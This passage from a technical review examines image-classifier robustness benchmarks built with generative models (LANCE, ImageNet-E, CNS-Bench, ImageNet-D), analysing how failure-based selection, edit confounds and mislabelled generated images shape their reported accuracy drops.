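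Reconstructing the photographs without edits hardly affected accuracy, so passing an image through the generator is not harmful in itself. But this control can't rule out damage from the edits, which change the image far more. The FID to the original photographs was 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the edited images, although some of that increase comes from the intended change.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Prabhu and colleagues also had people rate realism. Fifteen people looked at samples from 50 edited images and gave average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for the success of the edit. Background edits got the lowest success rating (3.3), partly because the generator sometimes changed the wrong region.

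The raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. Wrong labels on the other 5% could account for much of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop. If a classifier had recognized 80% of those objects before the edit and none afterwards, it would lose 4 points, although this estimate is rough because the sample was so small. One edit that made the label wrong turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar".

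Some edits also changed things that weren't in the caption. Replacing "woman" with "lifeguard" made the person muscular and changed her apparent gender, and replacing "people" with "athletes" changed their apparent race. If a classifier fails on such an image, the experimenter can attribute the failure to the edit as a whole, but not necessarily to the word that changed.

LANCE is most useful for finding weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits and looked for the groups that most affected a model's confidence. They found that ResNet-50's recognition of dog sleds depended on the breed of dog. An experimenter listing nuisances in advance might not have included dog breed.

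#### Regenerating everything except the object

ImageNet-E needs no prompts. Li and colleagues used a mask, an outline of the object that annotators had drawn, to keep the object while a diffusion model regenerated the background. At each step, their program puts the object back into the picture with the right amount of noise:

x_(t−1) = M · x_object + (1 − M) · x_background

The mask M is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere. The diffusion model fills in the background around the object step by step, so the edge between them is less abrupt than in a cut-and-paste image. In tests that changed the size of objects, this blending gave a Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) of 32.59, compared with 50.64 for simple pasting.

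ImageNet-E measures how busy an image's background is with a Fourier transform, which splits the image into wave patterns of different widths, and adds up the strengths of those patterns. It then pushes each denoising step towards a higher sum for a busier background or a lower sum for a plainer one. It also changes the object's size, position and angle. It applies 11 edits to each of 4,352 animal photographs from 373 classes, producing 47,872 images.

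The table shows how many points of accuracy four models from 2023 or earlier lost. For the "noise only" column, the program added noise to the photograph and removed it again without pushing the background in either direction.

| Model | Original accuracy | Noise only | Simpler background | Busier background | Object filling 5% of the image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 21.3 |
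| ViT-B | 95.4% | 0.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.0% | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 25.3 |

Simpler backgrounds also lowered accuracy, although Li and colleagues expected them to make objects easier to recognize. Some of the loss must therefore have a cause other than complexity, perhaps the loss of a familiar setting or flaws in the generated background. The difference between the last two background columns is a better estimate of the effect of complexity, for the same reason that ImageNet-9 compares two kinds of pasted background. This difference is 6.1 points for ResNet-50 but only 1.1 for ConvNeXt-B.

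Because the object's pixels barely change, a new error in the background tests must come from the background or from how the object and background fit together. This is the tightest control of any method in this section, but the range of tests is narrow. The method needs a mask for every photograph, and it can't make a backpack out of leather, because it preserves the object's surface. Li and colleagues also left out classes of manufactured objects such as stoves.

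The benchmark can rank models differently from ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 trained with Stylized ImageNet does better than an ordinary one on ImageNet-C, but it lost more accuracy on ImageNet-E, an average of 17.0 points against 15.7. Li and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness they had found by training a ResNet-50 on images with randomly replaced backgrounds. Its accuracy rose by 1.5 points on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the training made it a better classifier in general but did not narrow the gap between its accuracy on the two datasets.

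### Adjustable severity: CNS-Bench

An experimenter can prompt a model for an image with or without snow, but can't easily prompt it for 20% more snow. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench to vary nuisances such as snow gradually, as ImageNet-C does with its five severity levels.

#### Sliders

Their method uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to modify a large network. Instead of retraining a whole matrix of weights, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices, which contain far fewer numbers. Dünkel and colleagues trained such an adapter to change the generator's output from "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow". They then scaled the adapter's effect:

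θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

θ stands for the generator's original weights, θ_LoRA for the adapter's changes, and s for the severity. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and at s = 2 the changes to its weights are twice as large as at s = 1. Dünkel and colleagues call this a slider.

They switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the denoising steps. With 100 steps, the first 25 run without it and set the layout, so the fox stays in place while the snow builds up around it. They also used the same seed at every severity, and used learned class words to keep the objects close to ImageNet's.

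The benchmark has 14 shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather or air conditions, such as snow, rain, fog and sandstorm. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 100 classes and each shift, 1,400 in all, which took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors. Generating the images took another 350 hours. They made 420,000 images at six values of s from 0 to 2.5, then used an automatic filter to remove out-of-class images, which left 192,168.

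#### Failure points and changing rankings

A series of images with increasing severity has a failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier gets the label wrong:

failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

A classifier's failure point is the lowest severity tested at which it misclassifies the image. If it recognizes a fox at severities 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, its failure point is 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues found that failures increased gradually as snow became more severe, while many of the failures on cartoons occurred around 1.5.

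They tested more than 40 classifiers, all released before 2025. The table shows accuracy for five of them, averaged over the 14 shifts.

| Model | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 94% | 93% | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
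| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

The ranking of the models depends on the severity. As severity increases, CLIP moves from below ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B to above them, and DINOv2 overtakes ConvNeXtV2-H. Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking by accuracy drop changes too. In the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models at low severity but more at high severity. A single average hides these changes, so they recommend reporting results for each severity.

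Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Dünkel and colleagues treated two models as different whenever their one-sigma confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a lenient test. They also saw rankings change with severity on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the finding is not specific to generated images.

Their comparison of architectures is less secure. They report that a modern vision transformer, DeiT3, is more robust than ConvNeXt, with a relative corruption error of 0.610 against 0.686 (lower is better). But when they corrected for ordinary accuracy, using an approach similar to effective robustness, ConvNeXt was more robust. Larger models had smaller drops, but their higher ordinary accuracy explained that advantage too.

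#### What the slider changes

Because the seed and the early steps stay the same, an experimenter can trace a failure to the slider far more safely than to a changed prompt. But the slider may change more than the snow. Dünkel and colleagues trained it on how the generator depicts a fox in heavy snow, which may include a thicker coat or different light. They acknowledge that, with such confounders, a failure can't always be attributed to the named nuisance alone.

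The severity of the shift also does not rise evenly with s. In a user study, people could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of images at s = 1, compared with 84% at s = 2.5. When s rose by 0.5, CLIP rated the image as a better match for the shift in only 73% of cases. Because each adapter was trained separately, snow at s = 2 may not be comparable with fog at s = 2, or even with snow at s = 2 on another class.

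Some of the errors on cartoon images may not be real failures. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may switch abruptly to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That label describes something in the picture, as "elephant" does for a cat with elephant skin.

### Newer generators

All these benchmarks use early versions of Stable Diffusion, except ImageNet-E, which uses another early diffusion model. Researchers still build on them; for example, *SeFaR* (2026), a paper on robustness testing, cites ImageNet-D, LANCE and CNS-Bench. Generators have improved greatly since these benchmarks were made, so researchers can now check Zhang and colleagues' prediction that better generators will make better tests.

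Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They used each one to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained classifiers on those images alone, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to be less accurate, even though those generators followed prompts better. Object detectors showed the same pattern. On a standard measure, a detector trained on ImageNet photographs scored 20.2, one trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) scored 11.9, and one trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025) scored 3.1.

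The main reason seems to be a loss of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close to them in CLIP's vector space. Many newer generators produced attractive pictures that were tightly clustered and had low coverage. Classifiers trained on photographs recognized these pictures increasingly well.

This study is about training images, and the requirements for test images are different. A generator that follows prompts more faithfully should leave out the requested wheat field behind a backpack less often and produce fewer pictures with the wrong label, which would make a benchmark more trustworthy. But a narrow range of easy pictures weakens the claim about variety. If every backpack in a wheat field looks much the same, thousands of them test little more than a few would, and a benchmark's makers would have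 to discard even more images to find difficult ones.

Coverage rose considerably when Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced the class names in their prompts with two- or three-sentence descriptions of real photographs. ImageNet-D's prompts are closer to bare class names, because they specify one nuisance and leave the rest of the scene to the generator. But the more detailed prompts barely improved texture and other fine detail, which still differed from those in photographs. This is a particular concern for tests of unusual textures and materials.

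The compression that these generators use is part of the problem. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder and trained a classifier on the results, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. When they kept only the fine detail in the images, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

Generators also leave recognizable traces in their images. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a classifier can identify with near-perfect accuracy which model made an image. Its accuracy was still 99.43% after the researchers cut the images into 32-by-32-pixel patches and shuffled them, so the traces do not depend on the overall composition. With only 10 training images per generator, a ResNet-50 reached 61% accuracy.

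A trace that one network can be trained to detect doesn't necessarily cause errors in another network that classifies objects such as backpacks. Prabhu and colleagues' reconstructed photographs caused almost no extra errors, which suggests that the traces are often harmless. But a test set from a single generator can't show whether errors come from a weakness in the classifier or a peculiarity of the generator. Running the same prompts through several generators would help, because a failure that appeared with all of them would be harder to attribute to any one. None of the benchmarks described here does this.

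## How ImageNet-D selects hard images and what its scores show

Before any selection, the generated images were easy for CLIP. Zhang and colleagues report that a large version, CLIP ViT-L/14, was right on 95.79% of the images with varied backgrounds, 94.02% of those with varied textures and 93.75% of those with varied materials. It scored 74.64% on ImageNet photographs and 66.91% on ObjectNet.

Zhang and colleagues kept an image for ImageNet-D only if CLIP ViT-L/14 and three other models had all misclassified it, so CLIP ViT-L/14 would score zero on the final 4,835 images. The ordinary classifiers and other CLIP models in their paper score between 7% and 22%.

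### Which photographs and labels the comparison uses

CLIP's lead of about 20 points on the generated images depends partly on how many classes each score covers, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. The paper's unusually low ImageNet scores suggest that it used only a subset of the photographs, and the exact figures support this. The paper reports 29 ImageNet accuracies for ordinary classifiers and CLIP models, and every one matches a whole number of correct answers out of 6,250. ResNet-101's 67.66%, for example, is 4,229 correct answers. Only five in eight percentages with two decimals would match, so 29 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so 6,250 photographs would come from 125 classes. That is slightly more than ImageNet-D's 113, perhaps because some of ObjectNet's household categories cover several ImageNet classes.

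The number of labels each model could choose from is less clear. The ImageNet-trained classifiers probably chose among all 1,000, since a shorter list should have raised their scores rather than lowered them. The list CLIP used on the generated pool is unknown. If CLIP chose among 113 labels for the generated images and 1,000 for the photographs, some of its lead would come from the easier task.

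The pool is also likely to be easier because some of ImageNet's photographs have wrong labels or show multiple objects, as Volkov and colleagues found, whereas a prompt that names one object tends to produce one large, typical example of it.

### Selection by shared failures

Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that would be hard for models that did not exist yet. They could not search for those models' errors directly, so they used existing models as surrogates and kept the images that all of them got wrong:

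H = { x in the pool : f₁(x) ≠ y, f₂(x) ≠ y, f₃(x) ≠ y and f₄(x) ≠ y }

Here y is the class named in the prompt for image x, and f₁ to f₄ are the four surrogates. Three are CLIP models: ViT-L/14, a version of it that takes larger images (336 pixels wide), and one built on a ResNet-50. The fourth is an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Graduate students and crowd workers then checked the selected images.

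To choose the number of surrogates, Zhang and colleagues built trial sets from images that one to eight models all got wrong. The other four candidates were CLIP's ResNet-101 and ViT-B/32 versions, an ordinary ViT-L/16 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. They tested each trial set on three target models, CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Adding surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy, but by less after the fourth.

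The experiment supports the claim that failures transfer from one model to another, with two reservations. First, LLaVA, one of the target models, encodes images with CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also one of the surrogates. Second, wrongly labelled images pass the filter easily. If a prompt asks for a backpack and the picture shows only a wheat field, every competent model will miss the label. Unless people had already removed such pictures, each added surrogate would have raised their share of the trial set, which would also have lowered the targets' accuracy.

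#### How small a share survives

Shared failures, the images that every surrogate model misclassifies, are rare in the pool. They cannot be more common than the failures of the most accurate surrogate, and CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified only 4.2% of the background images, 6.0% of the texture images and 6.3% of the material images.

A rough count of the pool is consistent with these limits. Zhang and colleagues used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly for a training experiment. If those images came from the same pool as ImageNet-D, the pool held at least 116,000 images, and ImageNet-D is at most about 4% of it.

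The selection also changed the proportions of backgrounds, materials and textures. Backgrounds account for 3,764 of the final images, materials for 573 and textures for 498, so the total score mostly reflects backgrounds. But materials produced the most hard images relative to the number of pairs, with about 16 final images for every 100 pairs of object and material, compared with 9 for textures and 7 for backgrounds. If the generator made equally many images per pair, images with unusual materials were the most likely to pass both the filter and the human check.

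The hard images are spread unevenly across classes, with an average of 43 per class and a long tail. A model's total score therefore depends most on the classes whose images the surrogate models misclassified most often.

### Results for classifiers and CLIP models

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of the 20 that classify images without a written question.

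| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Background | Texture | Material |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 60.86% | 10.49% | 9.94% | 10.84% | 13.79% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% | 12.38% | 13.65% | 13.44% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.18% | 14.40% | 13.79% | 13.86% | 18.85% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.06% | 9.25% | 8.69% | 11.24% | 11.17% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 12.00% | 10.49% | 16.87% | 17.63% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06% | 21.61% | 18.73% | 33.33% | 30.37% |
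| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 21.90% | 20.64% | 22.89% | 29.32% |

ViT-B/16 drops the most, by 60 points. The CLIP models score about twice as high as most of the others, even though three of the four surrogates are CLIP models.

Zhang and colleagues observe that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on ImageNet-D. This is only loosely true of the 17 classifiers that are not CLIP models. Their ImageNet scores have a correlation of about 0.65 with their ImageNet-D scores, compared with 0.98 for their ObjectNet scores. VGG16 beats the wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet-D despite being 8 points less accurate on ImageNet.

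The two CLIP models in the table are practically tied on ImageNet-D, although ViT-B/16 beats ViT-B/32 by 11 points on ObjectNet's photographs (54.87% to 43.67%). This may be because ViT-B/16 shares more mistakes than ViT-B/32 does with the larger CLIP models used to select the images for ImageNet-D.

### Vision-language models had only two options

The other five models reply in free text. Each chose between the true class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest confidence, so a random guess is right half the time.

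| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Background | Texture | Material |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% | 71.81% | 72.48% | 72.50% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 49.65% | 52.89% | 40.53% | 36.28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08% | 71.95% | 73.31% | 67.27% | 67.08% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (13B) | 86.83% | 72.90% | 75.91% | 64.56% | 60.39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 85.83% | 64.76% | 68.77% | 46.67% | 54.11% |

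MiniGPT-4's 17-point drop in accuracy is not directly comparable with ResNet-101's 55-point drop, because MiniGPT-4 can score 50% by guessing. Suppose a model answers correctly without guessing on a share k of the images and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1. By this estimate, MiniGPT-4 answers correctly without guessing on 78% of the ImageNet photographs and 44% of the ImageNet-D images, a drop of 34 points.

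On textures and materials, LLaVA scores below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of how the wrong option was chosen. Each question offers the true class and the wrong class in which CLIP ViT-L/14 was most confident. CLIP misclassified every image in ImageNet-D, so the wrong option is always the class it predicted, and LLaVA uses the same encoder. The encoder can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of it and scores 71.95%.

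The same rule gives an easier wrong option on most ImageNet photographs. CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet correctly, and on those images its most confident wrong class is only its second choice. Part of each model's drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-D therefore comes from harder wrong options. Kisel and colleagues traced the inflated multiple-choice scores in their comparison to similarly easy wrong options.

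The order of the options could also affect the scores. The paper's prompt template puts the true class first. If the testers never shuffled the two options, a model that tends to choose the first one would score high regardless of the picture.

Zhang and colleagues point out that LLaVA-NeXT does worse than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D although it does better on MMMU, a test of multimodal reasoning. That holds for the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT in their main table, but the 13B version in their supplement scores slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5, 72.90% to 71.95%.

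### Filtering by failure measures shared errors

A model can score low on a set of other models' failures even if it rarely fails. Suppose a surrogate model and a target model each classify 95% of a pool of 10,000 images correctly. Each makes 500 errors, and the test set consists of the 500 images that the surrogate misclassified. The target's score depends entirely on how many of those images it also misclassifies.

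| Errors that both models make | Target's accuracy on the pool | Target's accuracy on the test set |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 (what independent errors would give) | 95% | 95% |
| 250 | 95% | 50% |
| 500 | 95% | 0% |

More generally, with any number of surrogates:

accuracy on the selected set = 1 − P(target and all surrogates wrong) / P(all surrogates wrong)

ImageNet-D contains only a small share of the generated image pool, so even a very low score on it has little effect on accuracy over the whole pool. If shared failures, the images that several models all misclassify, made up 4% of the pool, ResNet-101's errors on them would lower its pool accuracy by about 3.5 points. Its accuracy on the other 96% is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report pool accuracy only for CLIP ViT-L/14.

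An ordinary classifier could get 90% or more of pictures with strange backgrounds, textures and materials right and still score 12.64% on ImageNet-D, because the benchmark selects hard images. ResNet-101's drop of 55 points therefore doesn't measure the effect of those backgrounds, textures and materials.

#### The same selection on ordinary photographs

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the effect of selection. They collected the ImageNet photographs that the surrogate models all misclassified and called the set ImageNet (Failure). These photographs kept their original backgrounds, textures and materials.

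| Target model | ImageNet | ImageNet (Failure) | ImageNet-D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA (two options) | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 (two options) | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 57 points on the photographs and 46 on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that failures on generated images transfer to new models about as well as failures on photographs do. But the experiment also shows that selection alone can produce drops this large.

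The comparison somewhat overstates how hard the photographs are, because selecting images on which every model disagrees with the label also selects mislabeled ones. CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies about 75% of the photographs correctly, so at most about 25% can be shared failures, and about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Mislabeled photographs could therefore make up much of ImageNet (Failure), whereas people had checked ImageNet-D's images. If half the selected photographs were mislabeled and CLIP ViT-B/16 matched none of those labels, it would score about 22% on the other half, almost the same as on ImageNet-D. Even with that generous correction, ordinary photographs would be about as hard as generated images after the same filtering.

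#### ImageNet-A and the model that filtered it

ImageNet-A, an older test set, shows how scores on a filtered benchmark change as models improve. It contains web photographs of 200 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified. When Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the slope rose sharply at the ResNet-50. Less accurate models scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

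On test sets that nobody had filtered for images a model got wrong, accuracy fell less at first, but later models regained the lost accuracy slowly. Taori and colleagues concluded that filtering against a model does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. They compare this to Swag, a filtered language test of common sense. When researchers published it, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

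How hard a model finds ImageNet-A depends on the type of model as well as its ImageNet accuracy. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) lists CLIP ViT-L/14 at 75.5% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50, and at 70.8% on ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-50 used for the filtering gets nothing right. InternVL's documentation lists InternVL-C, a larger model trained on images and text, at 83.2% on ImageNet and 83.8% on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A has fewer classes, so equal scores do not prove that its photographs are as easy as ImageNet's, but little of the original difficulty remains for this model.

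ImageNet-D should be a more durable benchmark than ImageNet-A because it keeps only images that four models, including two large CLIP models, all misclassified. But variety among the four is limited, because the two CLIP models are the same network at different image sizes and a third model learned from the same kind of data. A model trained differently may therefore avoid many of their shared mistakes without being much better on the full pool of candidate images.

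### Do gains on ImageNet-C carry over?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that progress on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of robustness to the changes in ImageNet-D. They tested ResNet-50s trained with four methods that lower mCE: AugMix, DeepAugment, training on Stylized ImageNet (SIN) and adversarial noise training (ANT). In ANT, a second network learns to generate noise that makes the classifier mislabel images.

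| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 65.82% | 81.74% | 10.22% |
| SIN | 63.42% | 78.45% | 8.81% |
| AugMix | 66.88% | 74.70% | 8.75% |
| ANT | 65.95% | 76.74% | 10.09% |
| DeepAugment | 66.54% | 70.31% | 9.37% |

All four methods lowered mCE by 3 to 11 points, but none raised accuracy on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like ImageNet-C do not accurately represent robustness in their setting.

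The methods score close to the baseline on ImageNet-D. With 4,835 images and an accuracy near 10%, the standard error is about 0.4 points for one model and up to 0.6 for the difference between two. ANT is indistinguishable from the baseline, and DeepAugment's lower score could easily be due to chance. AugMix and SIN may be slightly worse than the baseline, since each classified about 70 fewer images correctly. So the results rule out a large improvement, but they are weak evidence that any method made the network less robust.

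A bigger problem is that all five networks share an architecture, ResNet-50, with one of the surrogates. The surrogate ResNet-50 scores zero on this set by construction. The baseline scores 10.22%, so either it is a separately trained copy or Zhang and colleagues scored it differently. If it is a separate copy, retraining the same architecture was enough to classify about a tenth of the surrogates' shared failures correctly, and the four special methods did about as well.

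That is still informative, because a training method that corrected many of a ResNet-50's mistakes about backgrounds would probably have produced a visible gain on images that all the surrogates got wrong, and none of these four did. But the images are the small part of the pool that two large CLIP models also misclassified, and data augmentation may correct such mistakes last. The four methods might improve accuracy on the rest of the pool, where a ResNet-50 presumably makes many errors that CLIP does not. Testing the five networks on an unselected sample, or on a set filtered without any ResNet-50, would settle this.

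The general claim is still plausible. Noise, blur and compression have little to do with unusual backgrounds, such as a badminton court behind a plunger, so there is no particular reason to expect a method designed for those corruptions to help with such images.

#### Architecture and more training data

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing a vision transformer with Swin, a transformer that compares patches within small windows, or with the convolutional ConvNeXt. Both replacements improved accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-D's backgrounds, but accuracy on textures and materials fell slightly. The texture and material sets have only about 500 images each, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at these accuracies, so the slight fall is weak evidence of a real decline.

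More training data had a clearer effect than augmentation. A ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, did better on all three parts of ImageNet-D than one trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, with the largest gain on backgrounds. Neither ConvNeXt was a surrogate, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the augmentation test.

### The case for a hard test set

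Filtering is practical because it yields far more errors to study for the same amount of human checking. A model that classifies 95% of a pool correctly would make about 240 errors on a random sample of 4,835 images from that pool. ResNet-101 makes more than 4,200 on the same number of images in ImageNet-D. Checking the whole pool would have meant paying people to look at more than 100,000 images.

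The shared failures also extend beyond the surrogate models. The three ordinary vision transformers took no part in the final selection, yet all score 12% or less. Something about these images misleads networks with different designs and training data.

The background probably caused some of the errors on ImageNet-D. CLIP ViT-L/14 labels a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. When Zhang and colleagues had CLIP find the ImageNet photographs most similar to ImageNet-D images, it often returned photographs with a similar background, or with an object that usually goes with that background. These are selected examples, however, and they do not show how many of the 3,764 background images models misclassify for that reason.

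The set is therefore useful for studying failures, and a model that scores much higher than its predecessors has overcome some of their common mistakes. But its scores are a poor estimate of how often models fail. Zhang and colleagues could have estimated that rate by also checking a random sample of the pool. A sample of 4,835 images would measure an accuracy of 95% with a standard error of about 0.3 points, and it would have let them compare the effects of backgrounds, textures and materials directly.

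### Scores of newer models

Few ImageNet-D scores for newer models seem to be public. In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues' project page had no leaderboard and showed only the original results. The name can also be confusing, because Rusak and colleagues had already used "ImageNet-D" in 2022 for an unrelated set with six domains, including paintings, clip art and sketches. Their best model's 29.2% error on that set's "Real" domain doesn't measure performance on the generated images.

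In the February 2025 tutorial *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, Sahota, an employee of Voxel51, which makes software for inspecting image datasets, tested Apple's AIMv2-Large. This encoder learns by predicting the next patch of an image and then the words of its caption. The model scored 41.92%, nearly twice the best score of any CLIP model in the original ImageNet-D paper.

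Sahota's test was a little easier than the original because the models chose only among the labels that occur in ImageNet-D. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07%, against 21.61% in the original paper, and the shorter list of labels may explain the difference. AIMv2-Large scored about 17 points higher than CLIP ViT-B/32 in the same test.

AIMv2-Large is also a larger network than CLIP ViT-B/32, so its lead does not show that its training method is better. CLIP ViT-L/14 is closer in size and would be the natural comparison, but ImageNet-D can't be used to compare them because CLIP ViT-L/14 was one of the models used to choose the images and gets all of them wrong.

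## Checking that generated images match their labels

A generated image takes its label from its prompt, but the generator does not always follow the prompt. A prompt for a backpack in a wheat field may produce an out-of-class image, one that shows the wheat field but no backpack. If a classifier predicts "hay" for this image, the benchmark counts an error even though the prediction describes the picture correctly.

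Altered photographs are more likely than generated images to match their labels, because ImageNet's annotators looked at the originals. Volkov and colleagues still found about 12% of the labels wrong, but photographs in which nobody sees the labelled object are rarer. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that no annotator selected the ImageNet label for 150 of 10,000 photographs. Blurring or restyling a photograph adds few new errors unless it hides the object.

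*Gen-n-Val* (2025), which describes a method for making training images, lists common faults in generated pictures: a missing object, the wrong category, several objects instead of one, and poor visual quality. Strong nuisances make such faults more likely. Dünkel and colleagues generated pictures from 100 classes with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style. They dropped every series whose unaltered picture failed a check by CLIP or a classifier, which left 2,966 pictures at each severity. The share that clearly showed the class fell from 98% at severity 1 to 71% at severity 2.5.

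### Selecting failures concentrates wrong labels

A classifier is nearly always marked wrong on an image that doesn't show its labelled class, so a test set built from classifier failures collects mislabelled images. Suppose 2% of a pool of 10,000 images are mislabelled, and every surrogate model gets them wrong. If the surrogate models also all misclassify 4% of the valid images, the selection keeps 200 mislabelled images and 392 valid ones. About 34% of the selected images then have the wrong label before any human check.

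Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

θ = πc / f

θ is the share of wrong labels among the selected images, π is their share in the whole pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that the selection keeps, and f is the share of all images that it keeps. In the example, θ is 0.02 × 1 / 0.0592, or 0.34. Adding surrogates lowers f but hardly changes c. If more surrogates cut the shared failures from 4% of the valid images to 1%, two thirds of the selected images would have wrong labels.

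Nobody has published how many images in ImageNet-D's pool don't show their labeled class. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified 4.2% of the background images in the pool, so the selection kept at most that share. If 2% of the pool's background images didn't show their labeled class and all the surrogate models misclassified them, about 48% or more of the selected background images had wrong labels before people checked them.

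Guo tested the effect on ImageNet's validation photographs, using Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels. ImageNet-D's rule, which keeps only images that four models all fail on, kept 10.8% of the photographs. Of these, 41.4% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. By the formula, the rule kept only about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs, because models often reproduce ImageNet's mistakes. Models are less likely to predict "backpack" for a generated image that doesn't contain one, so c is probably higher for generated images.

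ImageNet (Failure) is Zhang and colleagues' set of photographs that all the surrogate models misclassified. If a similar share of its labels were wrong, that would explain most of the gap between CLIP ViT-B/16's scores on that set and on ImageNet-D.

Human checks can remove the excess of wrong labels, but they don't always succeed. For ImageNet-A, people chose clear pictures of single objects after the filtering. Guo's annotator could judge 140 images in a sample of 200 and found that 10% of those 140 had wrong labels, a rate no higher than in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard contains images that a CLIP model misclassified. Its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label.

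### ImageNet-D's human check

Graduate students checked the selected images first. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many they rejected, which would have shown how many wrong labels the selection had collected. They then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to evaluate the labels. Workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each image:

1. Can you recognize the object named by the label, even if its background, texture, material or style is unusual?
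2. Could the object in the image be used as the object named by the label?

A yes to either question was enough for the image to count as valid. Workers practised on two images with the answers provided, then labelled up to 20 images per task. Each task included three kinds of control image:

- **Positive:** an image of the named object that several models classify correctly. The worker has to answer yes.
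- **Negative:** an image of something else, such as a ladle when the question is about a chair. The worker has to answer no.
- **Repeated:** an image that appears twice. The worker has to give the same answer both times.

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from ten workers per image and discarded the responses of anyone who failed a control. The 679 qualified workers submitted 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement.

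#### What the agreement figure covers

The paper's supplement gives the agreement for "sampled" images, and the number of tasks, 1,540, suggests that the workers did not see the whole set. Showing each of the 4,835 images to ten workers would take about 2,420 tasks of 20 images, even with no control images. The workers could have seen every image if 1,540 counts only the accepted tasks, but Zhang and colleagues would then have had to discard more than a third of the responses. The labels of many images therefore probably depend on the students' check alone.

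The meaning of "agreement" is also unclear. It could be the share of answers that were yes, the share of images that most workers accepted, or how often two workers gave the same answer. Under either of the first two definitions, the figure would be hard to reach if a third of the sampled images were still out-of-class, so the students probably removed most of the bad ones.

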